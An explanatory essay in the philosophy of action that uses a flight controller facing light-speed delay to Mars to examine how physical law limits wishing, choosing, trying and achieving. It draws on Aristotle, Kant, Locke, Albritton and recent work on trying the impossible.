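# Physical law and the will: what limits an agent's desires and what limits its actions

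## What is the difference between wanting, willing, trying and bringing about?

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something, as opposed to having something happen to you. One of its oldest questions concerns the gap between what an agent wants and what it can bring about. An agent is anything that acts for the sake of ends, and in most of the literature it is a person. Physical laws account for part of the gap. For example, energy is conserved, and no signal travels faster than light. A natural view is that such laws limit what an agent can achieve but leave it free to aim at anything. Whether this view is right depends on whether the laws limit the wanting, the deciding, the trying, the moving or the result.

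A flight controller on Earth is monitoring a crewed spacecraft at Mars, 12 light-minutes away. The readings on her screen left the spacecraft 12 minutes ago, and from their trend she works out that a pump will fail 3 minutes from now. She wants to warn the crew before it does. Radio travels at the speed of light, so a message sent now will arrive 9 minutes after the failure. Nothing is wrong with her, her transmitter or her judgement. To arrive in time, the message would have had to leave Earth at least 9 minutes ago, before the readings had reached her.

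The delay is realistic. NASA slides put it at roughly 4 to 24 minutes one way over the course of a Mars mission, while Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, gives up to 20 minutes and calls it unavoidable. Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, took the real shutdown of a cooling pump on the International Space Station in 2013 and worked out how its first two hours would go with a 20-minute delay each way. In 2013, ground controllers began restarting the loop at once, and the crew carried on with their normal work. At Mars, four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms, restart the pump and decide which systems to shut down, because the ground would not risk sending commands to a vehicle whose current state it did not know. The exercise was done on paper, with no crew in a simulator, but its main point needs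 only arithmetic, since the people on board have to deal with any fault that develops faster than a signal can make the round trip.

### From wish to outcome

Everyday talk of "the will" does not distinguish between several things that lie between the controller's wanting the crew to know of the fault and their knowing. She may wish that they knew. A desire is a state that favours some outcome, whether or not the agent can affect it, and a wish is a desire held without believing that one can fulfil it. She may intend to warn them, which commits her to doing it and guides her planning. She may try to warn them, which means setting herself to do it, whether or not she succeeds. Her body may move, as when her finger presses the transmit key. The outcome she wants is that the crew hear of the fault before it strikes. "Willing" is a general word for choosing, intending and trying, as opposed to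 merely desiring.

The psychologist William James argued in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the only direct outward effects of our will are movements of our own bodies, and that anything else we achieve by willing results from those movements. When the controller sends a radio wave to Mars, her will directly moves only her finger. The wave follows by way of a switch, an antenna and the laws of electromagnetism.

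Trying and moving are also separate, though this is harder to see because they nearly always occur together in healthy people. James collected clinical reports in which patients tried to move but the intended movement did not occur. The physician Strümpell had a patient, a boy, who had lost almost all feeling in his body. When someone held the boy's fingers still, he thought he was opening and shutting his hand. Another doctor stopped a patient's limb before it completed an intended movement, and the patient, whose eyes were closed, thought it had reached the intended place. James used these cases to argue that we need incoming sensations to guide a series of movements. They also suggest that a person can do everything involved in trying to move without the movement occurring. However, the boy's muscles may well have been pulling against the grip, so the reports separate trying from the motion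 of the hand, but perhaps not from every event in the body.

With the stages apart, one can say where each familiar obstacle breaks the sequence.

| Obstacle | Where it acts | What happens to the controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Before the intention, or between intention and outcome | She misses the trend and plans nothing, or she warns the wrong ship |
| Paralysis | Between trying and bodily action | She sets herself to press the key and her hand stays still |
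| Chains | Between trying and bodily action, from outside the body | Her muscles pull and her arm does not reach the key |
| Lack of tools | Between bodily action and outcome | She presses the key of a dead transmitter |
| Natural law | Between bodily action and outcome | Her message leaves at once and arrives 9 minutes late |

The entry for ignorance is double because of cases like those Aristotle described in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC. One man gives someone a drink to save him, but it kills him. Another means only to show how a catapult works, but sets it off. Both men intend something, try to do it and move their bodies, but cause an outcome they did not intend. Aristotle set such cases beside compulsion, where the cause lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries a man off. His body moves without his intending or trying to move it,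 so the later stages can occur without the earlier ones. In *Prohairesis, Voluntariness and Virtue*, Davies (2022) centres his reading on Aristotle's remark in the *Eudemian Ethics* that people do bad things under compulsion, but "no one decides under compulsion". On that view, force can determine what a person does without determining what they decide.

A missing tool and a law of nature sit at the same place in the table and may feel much alike to people in the control room, but they differ in what would remove them. A spare transmitter can replace a dead one, but nobody on Earth can get a new message to the crew within 3 minutes while the crew is 12 light-minutes away.

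### Wish and choice in Aristotle and Kant

The table records where each obstacle acts directly. An obstacle can also act earlier if the agent knows about it, and Aristotle's account of choice explains how. Translators render his word *prohairesis* as "choice" or "decision", and it is close to intention in the sense above. He held that we can wish for impossible things, such as immortality, and for possible things that we cannot bring about ourselves, such as the victory of a particular athlete. But he thought we choose only what we think we could bring about by our own efforts, and that anyone who claimed to choose something impossible "would be thought silly".

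He supported this by describing how we deliberate. Nobody deliberates about the solstices, or about whether the diagonal of a square is commensurable with its side, and no Spartan deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians, because no effort of his would bring it about. When we deliberate, we take an end for granted and work backwards. We ask what would produce the end, then what would produce that, until we reach something we can do ourselves, which is where we begin to act. If a step turns out to be impossible, we give up the search. In the controller's case, the crew will know in time if a message arrives within 3 minutes, and a message will arrive by then if it left 9 minutes ago. Nothing she does now can meet that condition, so she has nothing to choose.

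Aristotle counted what our friends can do for us as possible for us, since the process starts with us. Suppose a second crew in orbit around Mars could pass on the alarm in under a second. They could not help the controller now, because her request would also take 12 minutes to reach them. If she had asked them last week to watch the pump and call if it began to fail, the warning would have been within her power.

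Aristotle describes choice in two ways. In one passage, we choose what we *think* we can bring about. A little later he defines choice as "deliberate desire of things in our own power", which leaves out what the agent thinks. The two descriptions conflict when an agent is mistaken about what he can do. A new recruit at the next desk, for example, might believe that radio messages arrive instantly. He decides to warn the crew, plans the wording and presses the key, but the message arrives too late. He has chosen to warn them by the first description but not by the second. The first fits better, since his planning and commitment are as real as in any successful case. But then the same law, with the same delay, leaves the recruit with an intention and his experienced colleague with only a wish, because their beliefs differ. Physical law limits the outcome whatever anyone believes, but it limits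 the intention only through the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong in either direction. Someone who thinks an attainable thing is out of reach will never choose it, even though no law prevents it.

So the speed-limit picture is already too loose where it says that an agent is free to aim at anything. If aiming is wishing, that is so, at least as far as Aristotle's examples go. If aiming is choosing, an agent who understands its situation cannot aim at what it knows to be impossible. (Whether it could still *try* is disputed, and the answer turns on what trying involves.)

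Two thousand years later, Immanuel Kant made the same distinction in different terms. He defined the faculty of desire as the power to cause objects to exist through one's representations of them. In this sense, to want a cup of tea is to be in a state that can bring one about. His *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797) divides the activity of this faculty into choice and wish. The activity is choice when the agent is conscious that its action can produce the object, and wish when that consciousness is missing.

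Kant's definition makes wishing for the impossible odd, because the wish is then a causal power directed at something it cannot cause. Kant accepted this. Fix and Pendlebury, in *The Rational Faculty of Desire*, quote him as calling wishes states in which the faculty is "in contradiction with itself", and they read a wish as an act of the will that is frustrated by its own nature. They also point out that choice requires an alternative as well as an ability. We cannot choose to lift a mountain because we lack the ability, and we cannot choose to take up space because we have no alternative. A set of Kant's lecture notes likewise limits choice to cases where the opposite of what I desire is also in my control. Natural law can therefore remove a choice by making something either impossible for us or unavoidable.

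Aristotle, James and Kant use "wish" in slightly different senses. Aristotle distinguished wishing from choosing partly by their objects. We wish for ends, such as health, and choose the means, so we can wish for something attainable. James used the word only for desires that come with a sense that attainment is impossible. Kant required only that the person not be conscious of having the power to attain the object, so his sense includes someone who has no opinion about whether they can. The definition of a wish given above follows Kant.

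### Grades of possibility

Of these examples, the athlete's victory is possible, while immortality and the mountain are impossible in different ways. Philosophers distinguish kinds of possibility by what something must be consistent with to count as possible.

A thing is logically possible if it involves no contradiction. A signal that crosses 12 light-minutes in 3 minutes is logically possible, but it is not physically possible, because it conflicts with the laws of nature. According to a usual definition, set out in *Regularity attacked / Necessitarianism defended*, an event is physically possible if and only if the statement that it occurs is consistent with all the physical laws taken together. An event can therefore be physically possible even if it never happens or nobody has the means to bring it about. Mining a planet of another star breaks no law that we know of, but it is not technically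 possible, because nobody has the equipment. The narrowest grade is what is possible for a particular agent now, given its powers, its position and the time left. Engineers know how to build an alarm that monitors a pump, but the controller cannot install one at Mars in the next 3 minutes.

A limit on action can be partly physical and partly technical. Parisi and colleagues report that Apollo crews on the Moon had a round-trip communication delay of about 3 seconds because of the speed of light, and that planned lunar missions expect 5 to 14 seconds because of added delays in NASA's communications network. Better engineering could in principle remove the added delays, but not the 3 seconds due to the Moon's distance and the speed of light.

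The last grade changes from minute to minute. Aristotle observed that you cannot call back a stone once you have let it go, although it was in your power not to throw it. Ability can similarly be general or specific. The controller has the general ability to warn crews, which she uses most weeks, but she lacks the specific ability to warn this crew of this fault.

Not everyone defines physical possibility as consistency with the laws. Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*, argues that another notion, the philosopher John Norton's "empirical possibility", cannot coincide with this one and better fits how practising physicists judge what could happen. Even those who keep the standard definition must apply it carefully. In the controller's case, the laws exclude a warning that reaches the crew within 3 minutes only given the crew's distance, since they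 would allow it if the crew were in orbit around the Earth. Many claims that something is physically impossible likewise depend on facts that the speaker holds fixed without saying so.

### Determinism

Suppose we hold fixed all the facts about the world at one moment, including the state of every particle in the controller's brain. Determinism is the thesis that these facts and the physical laws together allow only one future.

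Determinism is a different kind of claim from the claim that nothing travels faster than light. The light-speed limit excludes every future in which a message the controller sends now reaches Mars before minute 12. It leaves open whether she presses the key at once, waits, or sends instructions for repairing a pump that will have failed by the time they arrive. If determinism is true, the laws and the present state settle whether she sends a message, when she sends it and what it says. Neither claim implies the other. The light-speed limit could hold in a world where some events have no determining cause, and a deterministic world could have no top speed. If light is the fastest signal, the controller's warning comes too late whether or not the world is deterministic.

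Confusing the two makes physical law look more or less restrictive than it is. Suppose she never telephones her supervisor, although the telephone is on her desk and she knows the number. If determinism is true, the laws and the whole present state together rule out the call just as they rule out the timely warning. But only the warning is blocked by the speed of light, and only the warning would still have failed if she had done her utmost. Philosophers disagree about whether she could still have made the call, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* explains. Compatibilists hold that she could have acted differently even if the past and the laws entail what she did. Incompatibilists hold that free action requires more than one future to be open to her, given the same past and laws.

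## Is the will less free when action is blocked?

Everyone agrees that chains take away some of a person's freedom, but philosophers disagree about whether they make her will less free. This dispute matters for the speed-limit picture because chains and laws of nature can both stop a person from doing what she wants. If being unable to act makes the will less free, the speed of light limits the controller's will as well as her message. Otherwise, natural law could restrict what she achieves without making her will any less free.

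### Liberty as the power to do what one wills

In chapter 21 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to motion. The definition applies to water held in by its banks as well as to prisoners. Hobbes called a man free if, in the things his strength and wit allow him to do, he "is not hindered to do what he has a will to". Threats do not count as hindrances. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does so freely, since he could have kept them.

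Hobbes thought that "free will" properly refers only to the liberty of the man, who is free when nothing stops him from doing what he wills. In another work he accepted "I can do if I will" but called "I can will if I will" absurd. Paul Russell uses this remark as an epigraph in *The Free Will Problem*. A century after Hobbes, David Hume gave a similar account in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He defined liberty as "a power of acting or not acting, according to the determinations of the will", and added that everyone has it except a prisoner in chains.

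An example from John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) shows why Hume's definition mentions not acting as well as acting. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room where there is a person he longs to see, and locks the door. The man wakes, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke says that he stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving, but is not at liberty, because he could not leave if he preferred to. On Locke's account, a person is free with respect to an action only if he would do it on choosing to do it and would refrain on choosing to refrain. A person can also will something without having any liberty in the matter, as when a bridge breaks under a man and he prefers not to fall but cannot stop falling.

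Hobbes and Locke disagree about whether sickness takes away a man's freedom. Hobbes says that chains take away a prisoner's liberty, whereas an illness that keeps a man in bed takes away his *power* to move, since the impediment lies in his own constitution. Locke says that palsy and the stocks both take away a man's freedom, because both stop him from moving his legs as he chooses.

The difference matters when the limit is a law of nature. No obstacle blocks the controller's signal, which already travels as fast as anything can. By Hobbes's definition, she lacks the power to warn the crew in time but has lost no liberty. By Locke's definition, she is not at liberty to warn them in time, because choosing to would not make it happen. Neither would say that her will has become less free, since both denied that a will is the kind of thing that can be free.

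Locke argued that freedom cannot belong to the will. He said that the will is a power to direct one's thoughts and movements, and that freedom is another power. Powers belong to agents and not to other powers, so asking whether the will is free is like asking whether sleep is swift or virtue square. Bernard Williams (1986), in *How Free Does The Will Need To Be?*, inferred that on Locke's view it also makes no sense to ask *how* free the will is. If Locke is right, then, we cannot sensibly ask whether chains make the will less free.

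In *Free Will and Agential Powers*, Clarke and Reed accept that a power cannot have a power, but argue that we can still ask whether a *person* is free in willing one thing or another. They cite the philosopher R. E. Hobart, who compared "free will" with "free trade", which refers to the freedom of persons in trading. Locke also argued that freedom to will would need one will to decide the acts of another, and so on without end. This is a good objection to explaining freedom in willing as the power to will if one wills, and Clarke and Reed conclude that a different explanation is needed. They start from the ordinary thought that it is sometimes up to us what we will.

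They count two things as willing: making a decision and beginning an attempt. When a golfer putts, her intention activates motor neurons in her brain, signals travel to her muscles, and then her arms, the club and the ball move. Only the early part of this process, in her head, is an act of will. One of their reasons is that her hands can move quickly or slowly and follow an arc, and it seems wrong to describe willing that way. With this definition, the question about chains makes sense again. Is what a chained person decides, or begins to attempt, any less up to her?

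### The chained man

Before Locke, René Descartes held in article 41 of *The Passions of the Soul* (1649) that the will is by nature so free that nothing can ever constrain it. He had already compared the human will with God's in the *Meditations* (1641), in a passage that *Freedom and determinism* quotes. He argued that God has far more knowledge and power than we have, but that God's will, considered strictly as will, "does not seem any greater than mine". On this view, the power to carry out what one wills is not part of the will, so imprisonment does not make a person's will less free.

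Elizabeth Anscombe took the opposite view in her essay "Soft Determinism". She wrote that a man who cannot walk because he is chained up "has no 'freedom of will' to walk", and she expected everyone to agree. She treated "he can walk" as equivalent to "he has freedom of the will in respect of walking", so the chains make both false. Soft determinists are compatibilists, and many of them identified free will with the absence of external constraint. But if chains remove freedom of the will by making it impossible to walk, one can ask why a brain state that makes walking just as impossible, given the laws of nature, should leave that freedom intact.

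In "Freedom of Will and Freedom of Action", his 1985 presidential address to a division of the American Philosophical Association, Rogers Albritton rejected the premise, which Anscombe thinks everyone will accept. If you chained him up, he says, you would take away much of his freedom of movement and so reduce "my already unimpressive capacity to do what I will". But he does not see that his will would be any less free. The Information Philosopher, a website on the free will problem, reprints several passages from the address.

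Albritton says he does not understand the phrase "freedom of will to walk". He thinks it confuses free will, an obscure idea, with the physical ability to walk, a fairly clear idea that has nothing to do with free will. He writes, "Where there's a will, there just isn't always a way." Once we separate will from ability, we can describe everything the chained man has lost as a loss of ability.

So far this is closer to a refusal than a proof, and Anscombe could answer that she understands the phrase. Locke's locked room gives Albritton better support. Suppose someone outside keeps locking and unlocking the door while the man inside talks to his friend. In Anscombe's usage, the man loses and regains freedom of will to leave with each turn of the key, although he notices nothing and the only thing that changes is what would happen if he tried the door. Whether he tries it is as much up to him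 when it is locked as when it is open. He might well discover the lock by deciding to leave and failing, which he could not do if the lock had taken away his freedom to decide.

A prisoner who knows about his chains is a harder case for Albritton. Aristotle held that nobody chooses what he thinks he cannot bring about, and Locke likewise remarked that a man may prefer flying to walking but never *wills* to fly. So the prisoner will not decide to walk, and the chains seem to have reached his will after all. (Whether he could still try to walk is a separate question.)

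However, the chains affect his decision only because he knows about them, and a false belief that he was in chains would have the same effect. If this were a loss of free will, we could make his will freer by lying to him about the chains. Anyone who learned that a shop had closed would also lose a little free will, since she could no longer decide to buy something there. It seems better to say that the prisoner has fewer things to decide but decides them as freely as before. One could object on Anscombe's behalf that a free will is worth little to someone with nothing left to decide, which may be true but doesn't show that the prisoner lacks free will.

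Albritton did not think he had shown the will to be free. He said he would not want his freedom to depend on the bare physical possibility that he might stay in bed for the rest of his life, or suddenly dissolve into a liquid on the rug. But he found it "an awful question" whether we are about as deterministic as alarm clocks. Determinism would threaten the will in a way that chains do not, because it would fix what the prisoner wills as well as what he does.

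### Weakness and compulsion

Albritton believed that the will is absolutely free, so he also had to explain cases in which the obstacle seems to lie inside the person. One of Locke's examples is a drunkard who sees that he is ruining his health and his estate. Between bouts of drinking he resolves to stop, but at the usual hour the craving returns and he goes to the tavern, telling himself that this is the last time. Nobody forces him to go, but many people would hesitate to call him free.

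Albritton answered that someone who gives in to a passion has a weak will, not an unfree one. He thought such a person still makes a choice, although the desire is not a reason for it. But he then has to explain how the desire affects the choice. If the craving acts on the drunkard like a shove, the drunkard seems to have lost some freedom. If it makes a drink seem worth having, it gives him a reason for his choice, which Albritton denied. Albritton needs some other kind of influence, and it is hard to say what that would be.

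Gary Watson began "Free Action and Free Will" (1987) with phobias, addictions, neuroses and brainwashing. He observed that we sometimes use "free will" to mean the kind of freedom that these conditions threaten, and that in this sense some people have free will and others do not. For example, a man with a severe fear of heights may be unable to bring himself to climb a ladder, even though his legs work and nothing blocks his way. In Watson's sense, we can say that this man's will is less free than other people's, which Albritton cannot accept. We need not say the same of a man in chains, so one can accept Albritton's argument about chains and still reject his claim that the will is always free.

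Watson found it unhelpful to explain the man's fear, or the drunkard's craving, as a desire too strong for anyone to resist. According to Metapsychology's review of his collected papers, *Agency and Answerability*, he argued that none of the standard cases of compulsive action involves an irresistible desire. When we call someone weak, we mean that he falls short of what we can reasonably expect of people, so the difference between an alcoholic and someone who eats Halloween candy against her better judgement depends partly on the standard we apply to them. Albritton could welcome this, because it lets him treat compulsion as an extreme form of weakness. But one could equally conclude that ordinary weakness already involves some compulsion, in which case calling the drunkard weak does not show that he is free.

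Paul Hoffman (1995), in *Freedom and strength of will*, compared Albritton with Descartes and distinguished how free a will is from how strong it is. Watson replied in the same issue that "strength" is ambiguous. It can refer to the will's input, which is how well a person's decisions hold up against the desires that press on them, or to its output, which is how well the person carries those decisions out. Descartes was thinking of output. When fear makes a man's legs start to run, he cannot simply will the fear away, but he can stop his legs, and people with strong wills find this easier. Albritton, as Watson pointed out, was thinking of input. Hoffman accepted the correction and concluded that Albritton and Descartes held directly opposed views of how weakness of will relates to freedom.

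The ambiguity matters because weakness of output resembles being in chains. A frightened soldier who decides to stand still but finds himself running has made a decision that his body failed to carry out, so his will may be as free as Albritton says the prisoner's is. The drunkard, by contrast, changes his mind about staying at home and goes to the tavern. His craving has affected the decision itself, so the argument about chains does not help to show that he decided freely.

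Practice can also make our volitions more effective. In a review of Hoffman's *Essays on Descartes*, Schmitter notes that Descartes compared the way habit changes us to the training of dogs. She suggests that habit may work by reshaping the brain so that our volitions come to have the effects we want. If so, a person could gain strength of will, in Descartes's sense, through a physical change that did not make the will freer.

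### Willing without movement

If Albritton is right about chains, a person should be able to go on willing a movement just as before when the movement does not follow. A patient described by William James seems to have done so when his doctor, Octave Landry, stopped his limb partway through a movement. James concluded that an act of will is complete once the mind has settled on the idea of the movement. Whether the body then moves depends on nerve centres outside the mind. But Landry's patient did not know that anything had stopped him, so his case does not show whether someone can go on willing a movement while knowing that the limb will not respond.

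People with paralysis who control computers through brain implants provide a better test. When the person attempts a movement, electrodes in the brain record the accompanying activity, and a program called a decoder works out which movement it was. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control in an individual with paralysis* (Willsey et al., 2025) reports a test of such a system with one man who had lost the use of his hands through a spinal cord injury. To train the decoder, he attempted to move his fingers along with an animated hand on a screen. The decoder then used his brain activity to move the animated hand.

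He could control three groups of fingers separately and move the thumb in two dimensions, which gave him four independent movements. In each trial, he had to move the fingers to more than one target position and hold them there. He reached 76 targets a minute on average, and each trial took 1.58 seconds. He then flew a simulated quadcopter around courses of rings by attempting finger movements.

The trial had only one participant, so it shows what is possible but not how well the system would work for other people. The man kept trying to move his fingers although his hands did not carry out the attempts, and these were specific enough for a program to tell which fingers he was trying to move and in which direction. By Clarke and Reed's definition, the activity in his motor cortex was part of the willing itself, since it was the beginning of an attempt. The injury had blocked the later part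 of the process, and the implant provided another route.

This fits Albritton's view well. When the researchers switched on the decoder, the man became able to fly the quadcopter. In Anscombe's usage, he also gained freedom of will with respect to flying it. But he had already been making the same kind of attempt during training, before the decoder responded to it, so it is hard to see what his will gained when they switched it on.

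Imagining a movement also activates motor areas of the brain, so the researchers relied partly on the man's understanding of their instructions to know that he was attempting to move and not just imagining it. The trial also did not test whether he could have willed anything else, since the decoder would have worked just as well if earlier events in his brain had fixed every attempt.

Paralysis from a spinal injury is also unlikely to make the will less free, because the damage lies below the brain, where willing takes place. But people with akinetic mutism, a condition that can follow damage to the inner surfaces of the frontal lobes, are awake and not paralysed, yet they hardly speak or begin any movement. Their injury seems to have reduced the willing itself, which is hard to reconcile with Descartes's claim that nothing can constrain the will.

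## Can an agent try to do what it believes is impossible?

If Aristotle and Locke were right, a prisoner who knows that his chains will hold does not decide to walk, but he may still be able to try. The flight controller is in a similar position, because she knows that any warning she sends now will arrive too late. If she presses the transmit key anyway, she may be trying to warn the crew in time, or she may only be pressing the key. If knowing about the delay prevents her from trying, the speed of light limits what she can try to do as well as what she can achieve, but it limits what she can try only through her beliefs.

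The answer depends partly on what counts as trying. *Trying without fail* (Holguín and Lederman 2024) describes someone who promises a friend to try to climb Everest, trains hard and buys plane tickets to Nepal, but has to cancel because of a pandemic. If a stranger asks whether she has ever tried to climb Everest, it would be misleading to say yes. If the friend asks whether she even tried, she can truthfully say that she did. The paper uses "try" in its most permissive sense, which is close to setting oneself to do something and requires only some effort, such as buying the tickets.

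### What a person who tries must believe

Philosophers disagree about what a person must believe in order to try to do something. On the strongest view, she must believe that she will do it. A weaker view requires only that she believe she probably will. The weakest view requires only that none of her beliefs rule out success.

Ordinary examples refute the first two views. Someone who buys a lottery ticket is trying to win, though she knows she will almost certainly lose. A golfer can try for a hole in one, and a thief can try to guess the combination of a safe, without believing that success is likely, let alone certain.

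But all of them think they might succeed, so they are consistent with the weakest view. McGinn defends a version of this view in *Trying*. He says he cannot try to jump to the moon, because he believes it is impossible. He could try to jump part of the way, or pretend to be trying to get there, but that would be a different attempt. He thinks even a man with no opinion on whether he could reach the moon would find it hard to try, so McGinn seems to require a positive belief that the action is possible. He also holds that nobody can try to do what she believes she cannot avoid, such as falling through space after being ejected from a spacecraft.

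On McGinn's view, someone who wrongly believed that she was paralysed could not try to walk, and so would not walk, even though her legs worked. A mistaken belief about the laws of nature could likewise stop her from trying something that the laws permit.

### Trying without hope

Thalberg's *Intending the impossible* (1962) describes a lifeguard who tries to revive a swimmer although he firmly, and wrongly, believes that the swimmer has drowned. In Kirk Ludwig's *Impossible doings* (1992), a man's broken-down car is blocking an angry neighbour. He believes that the battery is dead, but he tries to start the car to pacify the neighbour.

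The car owner is better evidence than the lifeguard, who may keep going because he still has some hope. The car owner has a reason to turn the key that does not depend on the car starting. Holguín and Lederman's examples also give people a reason to try that does not depend on success. A man who is certain that he cannot push over a brick wall might try to do so for exercise, or to prove that he is not strong enough. A teacher might try to trisect a 60-degree angle with only a straightedge and compass to show her class how such attempts fail, even though she knows that mathematicians have proved it impossible. If these people are really trying, then a person can try to do something while believing that it conflicts with the laws of nature, or even with mathematics.

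Defenders of the weakest view reply that these people are only pretending to try. Holguín and Lederman ask us to suppose that the wall unexpectedly falls over. It would be strange for the man to explain that he was only acting as if he were trying to push it over. They also suppose that he is demonstrating the wall's strength to shareholders of the company that makes it. If he is only pretending to try, the demonstration is a fraud, because the fact that the wall stays up is not evidence that it is strong.

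A defender could answer that the man was trying to push as hard as he could. He knew he could do that, and it would be enough to test the wall. This answer works less well when the goal a person believes is impossible guides what he does. Ludwig imagines that he has never played softball and believes he cannot hit a ball 50 metres. A friend insists that he can, so he swings with all his might to prove the friend wrong, and the ball travels 55 metres. Effort alone was not enough, because he also had to swing at an angle that would send the ball far. The defender can still say that Ludwig was trying to hit the ball as far as possible. But the friend had challenged Ludwig to show that he would fail even if he tried to reach 50 metres, and on the defender's view Ludwig could not take up that challenge.

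Some things do seem impossible even to try. If someone asks you to lift a rock while staying still, you may say you wouldn't know how to begin. A belief constraint would explain this, since you think moving is the only way to lift a rock. Holguín and Lederman's explanation is instead that you have not thought of a way to try. If you are asked to lift the rock with your mind, you can stare at it, screw up your face and imagine it rising. You are no more confident of success than before, but now you have something to do. This leaves open why screwing up your face counts as an attempt to lift a rock.

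### Typing across the Atlantic

Fred Adams put a similar question to Ludwig. Every attempt is an attempt to do something in particular. If Ludwig can try to do what he believes is impossible, it seems he could try to fly across the Atlantic by typing the summary of a philosophy paper. This is absurd, and a belief constraint explains why. Ludwig knows that typing has no chance of getting him across, so his typing cannot be an attempt to cross.

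Adams proposed three conditions for an activity to count as trying to do something. The agent must intend to do it, the intention must cause the activity in the right way, and the agent must not believe that the activity has no chance of success. Ludwig (1995), in *Trying the Impossible*, replied that these conditions are too permissive. Suppose a batter intends to hit the ball 50 metres but merely holds the bat out over the plate. He may think there is a slight chance that the ball will bounce off it and go that far, but he is still not trying to hit it 50 metres. Adams could reply that nobody who really intended a long hit would just hold the bat out, but then the lack of intention would explain why this is not an attempt, and the condition about belief would add nothing.

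Ludwig holds that an activity can be an attempt at some end only if the agent conceives of it as having that purpose. He compares attempts with tools. A badly made wrench may be unable to turn a bolt, but it is still a wrench, because a few specific repairs would let it do its job. If a wrench factory makes a steel ball by mistake, the ball is not even a defective wrench. There is no exact point at which a piece of steel becomes too unlike a working wrench to count as one.

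Some attempts that an agent thinks hopeless can be closer to success than others. We can measure the distance by how much the world, as the agent believes it to be, would have to change for the activity to work. If a driver believes that his battery is too low, turning the key can still be an attempt to start the car, since a little more charge would be enough. If he believes that the car has no engine, turning the key may not count as an attempt, however much he wants the car to start.

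Ludwig added the least resistance principle. Other things being equal, a person trying to do something must use the available means she believes most effective. If she believes none will work, she must use the one that would succeed with the smallest change to the world as she sees it. Adams had asked why making coffee in one's kitchen could not be an attempt to end world hunger. Ludwig answered that sending 30 dollars to UNICEF could be such an attempt, even for someone sure it will fail, because the world would have to change much less for the donation to work than for the coffee. The principle also rules out trying to cross the Atlantic by typing, since one could board a plane.

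He also held that trying requires a reason. Suppose a man has thought of a device that would start his car when he whistles, but has not built it. If he whistles now, he isn't trying to start the car, partly because he has no reason to whistle for that purpose. If he had installed the device and wanted to prove to someone that the battery was dead, he could be trying to start the car by whistling.

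By Ludwig's standard, the controller could try to warn the crew in time. She normally warns crews by radio, and this message would arrive in time if the ship were closer. She would need a reason to try, such as wanting to show the new recruit that the message will be late. Shouting at Mars would not count as trying, since she has a transmitter.

Holguín and Lederman agree with Ludwig that people can try the impossible, but they reject the least resistance principle. Suppose a man wants to show that only the weak section of a wall will give way. He can try to push the wall over at its strong section, although he knows that toppling it at the weak section would be much easier. A good tennis player can likewise try to beat a weak player with her worse hand. They add that the teacher's attempt to trisect the angle is a problem for Ludwig's conditions. Presumably this is because no change to the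 world, however large, would make the construction succeed, so her attempt is not *nearly* successful in his sense.

These objections suggest Ludwig's account needs repair, but they do not help Adams much. He needs a further condition to exclude the motionless batter, and that condition may exclude the typist too. Holguín and Lederman do not supply one. They suspect trying is a basic notion that we cannot analyse in terms of intentional action, which leaves Adams's question about the typist largely unanswered.

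### Trying to try

A belief constraint would also affect whether people can fail to try. We often try to do things and fail, or do things without trying. Holguín and Lederman call something a person does "agentially perfect" if, necessarily, anyone who tries to do it does it and anyone who does it tries to. Few things meet both conditions. Perhaps nobody can try to think about Confucius without already thinking about him, but a person can think about him without trying, as when someone mentions his name.

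On one view, trying is agentially perfect, which means that, necessarily, a person tries to do A if and only if she tries to try to do A. For example, trying to lift a rock and trying to try to lift it are, on this view, two descriptions of the same thing.

One of the paper's arguments compares trying with beginning. To begin to begin to quit drinking is just to begin to quit, and trying to try likewise seems to be just trying. Another concerns what it would be like to try to try and fail. Suppose a friend asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind and you reply, "No, but I did try to try." It is hard to say what went wrong. Screwing up your face differently would hardly have made you succeed in trying. And if someone advises you to try to try something impossible, you can follow the advice by pushing at a brick wall. This suggests that in trying to push it over you are also trying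 to try.

McGinn denies that anyone can try to try, even to open a letter. Holguín and Lederman discuss a more detailed objection, in which a yoga teacher tells students not to try to breathe from the diaphragm but to let it happen naturally. One student can't help doing it deliberately. He seems to be trying without trying to try, since he is doing his best not to try. Holguín and Lederman reply that he is not *consciously* trying to try, but that people try to do many things without thinking about it, such as spelling words correctly as they write. They add that someone can both try to do a thing and try not to do it. For example, a darts player may have learned that he hits the bullseye only when he tries to hit a point above it.

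If nobody could try to do what she believes is impossible, trying would not be agentially perfect. Suppose a woman knows that she cannot square the circle, which means constructing a square with exactly the same area as a given circle using only a straightedge and compass. By the belief constraint, she cannot try to square it. But suppose she wrongly rejects the constraint and believes that she *can* try. The constraint then does not prevent her from trying to try. She could therefore try to try to square the circle without trying to square it, and T(T(A)) would be true while T(A) was false.

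The argument can be run in either direction. Holguín and Lederman reject the constraint and keep agential perfection. They note that John Pollock, in 2002, used the same constraint to argue that we can fail to try. Agential perfection therefore gives little independent support to the case against the constraint, because anyone who finds the constraint more convincing will give up agential perfection instead. The case against it rests mainly on the wall, the softball and the angle. (The dispute also bears on decision theory, where some philosophers hold that an agent's options are the things it can try to do.)

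Even if trying is agentially perfect, people may sometimes be unable to try. Holguín and Lederman imagine a chip in a woman's brain that causes a fatal stroke as soon as it detects the neural activity that would normally come before a certain attempt. She cannot make that attempt, or try to make it. People with akinetic mutism may be close to a real example. The laws of nature may therefore limit trying directly, by limiting what a person's brain can do, whatever she believes about her chances.

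### Intending and deciding

The case for a belief constraint looks stronger for deciding than for trying. "I'm trying to push over this wall, though I know I can't" makes sense if the speaker wants to demonstrate the wall's strength, but "I've decided to push over this wall, though I know I can't" sounds wrong. Holguín and Lederman use this contrast to argue against the claim that the speaker is only acting as if he were trying. If we readily heard "try" as "act as if trying", we should just as readily hear "decide" as "act as if one had decided", but we don't.

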